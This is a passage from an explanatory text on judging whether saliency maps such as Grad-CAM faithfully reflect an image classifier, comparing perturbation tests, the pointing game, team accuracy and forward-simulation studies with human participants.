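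Perturbation tests are therefore not a neutral standard for correcting human judgement. They do have a clear advantage, because the tester runs the model and observes a change in its output, whereas a rater sees only the map and the image.

### Conditions for using human evaluations

Visual inspection can show whether people find a map readable, and it can suggest hypotheses about a model. It can also expose some faults, such as a map that stays the same when the network's weights are randomised, if the correct map should have changed. It can't show that a convincing map is faithful unless the viewer knows from another source what the correct map looks like, as with Yona and Greenfeld's joined photographs. With an ordinary classifier, anyone who forms a hypothesis from a map needs to test it on the model, for instance by removing the suspicious feature or retraining without it.

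The pointing game measures how well a method locates objects. On images with several objects, it can also show that the maps change with the class. But neither a hit nor a miss shows by itself whether a map is faithful. To use scores as evidence of faithfulness, researchers need independent proof that the classifier relied on the marked region. They also need to score maps that ignore the classifier, including a salient-object map and the output of an edge detector. If these maps score nearly as well as the method's, even a very high score is weak evidence of faithfulness.

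Team accuracy shows whether people make better decisions with a map, and for a hospital or factory that may be all that matters. In the lorikeet study, people did about as well with salient-object maps as with Grad-CAM, so team accuracy alone can't show that a map reflects the classifier. An experiment with such a control group can at least show whether the benefit depends on the attribution method.

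Forward simulation is the human task that comes closest to testing faithfulness. Although Jacovi and Goldberg object to human judgement, they list it among the ways researchers have tested whether an explanation leads to the same decisions as the model. The task needs a model that often disagrees with what people would answer, test inputs shown without maps, and a control group that sees maps made without the model. The 2021 experiment with huskies and wolves met all three conditions, and its result for Grad-CAM is the best evidence from human participants that a method's maps reflected what a particular network used.

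A failure in forward simulation is much harder to interpret, because many people in the 2026 experiment with simulated heatmaps did badly even when the heatmaps were perfectly correct. Before blaming an attribution method for a failure, researchers would need to show that people can learn the same rule from a map known to be correct.
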